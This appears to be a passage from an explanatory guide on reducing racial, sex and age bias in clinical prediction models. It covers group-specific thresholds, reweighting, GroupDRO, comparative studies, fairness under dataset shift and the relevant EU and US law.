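Where relabelling is impractical, a developer can treat the disease status of patients without a diagnosis as unknown instead of assuming they are healthy. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* compares this approach with ordinary training. One ordinary model predicted between 0.55 and 0.76 cases for every actual case, depending on race and ethnicity, while another predicted between 1.29 and 1.53. The new method's ratios ranged from 0.95 to 1.15. Setting a separate threshold for each group brought the average ratio to 1 for every model, although a model can reach that ratio and still flag the wrong people.

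### Group as an input, and separate models

Giving a model the group as an input helps it learn the gap between groups, which is the opposite of what balancing is meant to do. This suits real differences, such as those in breast cancer rates between women and men. If the gap is an artefact, the model will learn that too. Errors in recording the group also matter more. Among the 1,000 invented patients, the score of a group B patient with a shadow on the scan would rise from 27% to 75% if a clerk recorded the patient as group A.

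*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes developers both adding and removing this input to reduce bias. The better choice depends on whether the gap is real and what the other inputs already reveal.

Adding group membership to an ordinary logistic regression shifts the log-odds of all members of a group by the same amount. Fitting a separate model for each group also allows each sign of disease to count for more in one group than in another. But each model is then trained only on its own group's data, which leaves 20 cases for group B in the invented data. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* warns that separate models by race can overfit small groups and make implausible predictions. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) adds that racial categories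 overlap, and that separate models can suggest biological differences where the causes are social.

### Thresholds for each group

In the example with four test results, a 20% threshold misses 25% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 14% would give both groups the same false negative and false positive rates.

Raising B's prevalence to A's in the training data would lead to the same decisions, but separate thresholds don't require retraining and leave the scores as true probabilities. They also make it clear that the hospital would treat someone in B with a 14% risk and turn away someone in A with a 19% risk.

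A developer needs labelled patients from every group to set such thresholds. If a group has only 20 cases in the validation data, one more missed case raises its false negative rate by five percentage points. If the model ranks patients better in one group, it may also be impossible to equalise both false positive and false negative rates with fixed thresholds. The tool that Wang and colleagues used can then choose between thresholds at random, so two identical patients may receive different decisions.

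Thresholds that equalise the share of people flagged become outdated when prevalence changes. Asiaee and Aryan, in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, propose resetting them without waiting for new diagnoses. They first estimate each group's current prevalence p from unlabelled records. One way to do this starts from the share of the group that the model flags:

share flagged = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

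If the model flags 80% of actual positives and 10% of actual negatives, and it now flags 31% of a group, the group's estimated prevalence is (31 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 30%. With 500 records, sampling error alone gives this estimate a margin of about 6 points. The next step is to adjust the group's scores to the new prevalence and search for thresholds that flag the same share of every group with as few errors as possible.

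In a test on US census data, the procedure reduced the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a simulation, it reduced the difference from 10.6 points to 2.0 but widened the equalised-odds gap from 3 points to about 15. Setting new thresholds without estimating prevalence did almost as well, with a difference of 2.3 points.

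The procedure aims for demographic parity, which is usually the wrong goal for a disease that is truly more common in one group. But a hospital could stop after adjusting the scores and keep a single treatment threshold. This would give it up-to-date risk estimates, as long as it knows each patient's group and cases still look the same as before.

### What the law allows

The law may treat using group membership to train a model differently from using it to make predictions. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This permission suits weighting a training set better than recording every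 new patient's ethnicity to choose a threshold. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and extending the permission to other systems, so developers should check which text and dates apply. US law depends on the field. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from considering race or sex when they assess creditworthiness. In health care, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires organisations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use such attributes and to reduce the risk of discrimination. None of these US provisions expressly mentions weighting training data, so its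 legal status is less clear.

### Training for the worst-off group

After each training batch, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to groups with higher average error. Just Train Twice, which does not need group labels, trains one model and then a second with more weight on the records the first got wrong.

Extra weight on a group helps only if the model can do better on that group. Suppose none of the inputs predicts a disease. The best possible model would have an average log loss, the usual training error, of 0.50 in a group with 20% prevalence and 0.33 in one with 10%. GroupDRO would keep adding weight to the first group because its loss is higher, although no model could do better there. Wrong labels also raise a group's loss, so GroupDRO can add weight for that reason too.

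### Direct comparisons

Few studies compare these remedies on the same data. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* found attempts to reduce bias in 267 papers, only 19 of which compared existing methods of different types.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared standard training with nine alternatives on two large chest X-ray datasets. No method significantly outperformed simple balancing for the worst-off group. GroupDRO brought no significant improvement, and the two methods that work without group labels, including Just Train Twice, tended to produce worse models. Training a separate model for each group gave a lower AUROC than balancing in some comparisons. Methods that penalise unequal error rates equalised them only when the penalty was strong enough to make the model worse for every group.

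This study is easy to misread as support for prevalence balancing. Its balanced version equalised group sizes, not prevalence.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared reweighting, adversarial training, data augmentation and active learning, which prioritises uncertain or underrepresented records. It also tested replacing a network's last layer with boosted decision trees. This reduced differences between groups about as well as full retraining or better, with much less computation. Combining the trees with active learning reduced the differences most, both on the original dataset and at another hospital.

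This ranking is harder to interpret because they measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with prevalence even if the model is no better at detecting disease. A model that guessed at random would score about 0.18 for enlarged hearts in Black patients and 0.12 in White patients, because the label is more common among Black patients in their data.

Wang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for prevalence balancing, because they weighted records by both group and outcome. They used 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the US to predict early dropout. The recorded dropout rate was 60% among Black patients and 53% among White patients. The models were poor at distinguishing patients who dropped out early from those who did not, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69. This helps explain how a 7-point gap in prevalence led to gaps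 of 25 to 30 points in false positive rates.

| Model | Standard training | Reweighing | Constrained training | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

The table gives the difference between Black and White patients' false positive rates, in percentage points. Constrained training repeatedly adjusts the weights until error rates differ by no more than a set amount, then combines the resulting models at random. Group thresholds worked best for three of the models but poorly for the neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for new thresholds to make much difference. This explains the result only partly, because the effect of a threshold depends on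 how the scores rank patients, and extreme scores can still rank them.

All three methods often narrowed the gap by raising at least one group's error rate. Raising the threshold for Black patients reduces false alarms among them, but the model will usually also miss more of those who do drop out. If a positive prediction brings extra support, the group with more dropouts may receive less help. Removing race, age and other sensitive attributes from the inputs barely changed overall performance but did not eliminate the gaps.

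Whether reweighing reduced the disparity between age groups depends on the measure. It widened the difference in false positive rates between patients over 55 and everyone else from 5.3 to 7.5 points for gradient boosting, and from 4.4 to 7.4 for the neural network. But Wang and colleagues also divided the lowest rate among three age groups by the highest, and by that measure both models became more equal.

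None of these methods addresses a possible problem with the labels. Wang and colleagues counted patients as non-dropouts if they went to jail or the clinic expelled them for breaking rules. If jailing or expulsion is more common in one group, its recorded dropout rate will understate how many of its patients leave treatment early.

### Whether a correction holds at a new hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tests whether fairness corrections still work when a model is used in a new setting. The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four findings, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. One method was resampling, which probably balanced combinations of group and outcome. Others were GroupDRO and adversarial training, which uses a second network to remove information about the group.

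With standard training, the model's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Resampling sometimes narrowed gaps like this. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap with little change in AUROC. But for the "no finding" label, models with more equal error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

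The researchers then tested the models on five other datasets from the US, Spain and Vietnam. A model's overall AUROC on the original data predicted its AUROC on the new data well, but its fairness on the original data did not predict its fairness on the new data well. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping, models with smaller fairness gaps on the original data tended to have larger gaps on the new data. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

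Moving a model to a new dataset can harm one group more than another. One model trained on CheXpert had almost equal underdiagnosis rates for women and men. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Thresholds may explain some of these changes, because the researchers chose them separately for each dataset using a measure that depends on prevalence.

On average, models whose features contained the least information about the group had smaller gaps on new data than models chosen for having the smallest gaps on the original data. Adversarial training did best of the six methods. Achara and colleagues found that group information in a model's features does not reliably show whether the model uses a shortcut, so it is safer to use it for choosing between otherwise similar models than as proof that one is fair. A developer who can test on data from the new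 hospital should rely on that test instead.

### Why removing group information cannot help if nothing changes

Adversarial training is one of several methods meant to make a network's features independent of the demographic group. Jones, Glocker and colleagues published a proof in 2025 that such methods cannot be both effective and harmless if the deployment data have the same distribution as the training data.

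Like *No Fair Lunch*, the proof divides an image into signs of disease, X_Z, and features that reveal the group, X_A. It assumes that standard training keeps all the information that helps predict the label Y and ignores the rest. Removing group information is "effective" only if standard training would have kept some of it. That happens only if X_A improves predictions beyond what X_Z provides, so the statement

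Y ⊥ X_A | X_Z

must be false in the training data. Removal is "harmless" only if the remaining features predict the label as well as the whole image does. Those features can depend only on X_Z, so the same statement must be true in the deployment data. It cannot be both true and false of the same distribution.

Jones and Glocker think this explains why several comparisons, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, found no consistent benefit from removing group information.

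The proof does not cover prevalence balancing, but a similar argument does. With unlimited data, standard training learns the true probability of the label given the inputs, and no other scores have a lower expected log loss on data of the same kind. If balancing changes those scores and nobody corrects them, their expected log loss on that data must rise.

Unlike removal, balancing does not force the network to discard information, and recalibration can often reverse the shift in scores. The argument also assumes unlimited data and evaluation against the recorded labels, so balancing could still help where records are few or doctors have missed many cases in one group.

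Removing group information can help when the bias in the training data will be absent where the model is used. Jones and Glocker introduced three kinds of bias into medical training data and tested the models on unbiased data. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group and maintained it for the other when the images clearly revealed the group, but substantially reduced accuracy for both when the images revealed little about it. These experiments did not test balancing, but the effects of balancing also depend on how easily a model can infer the group.
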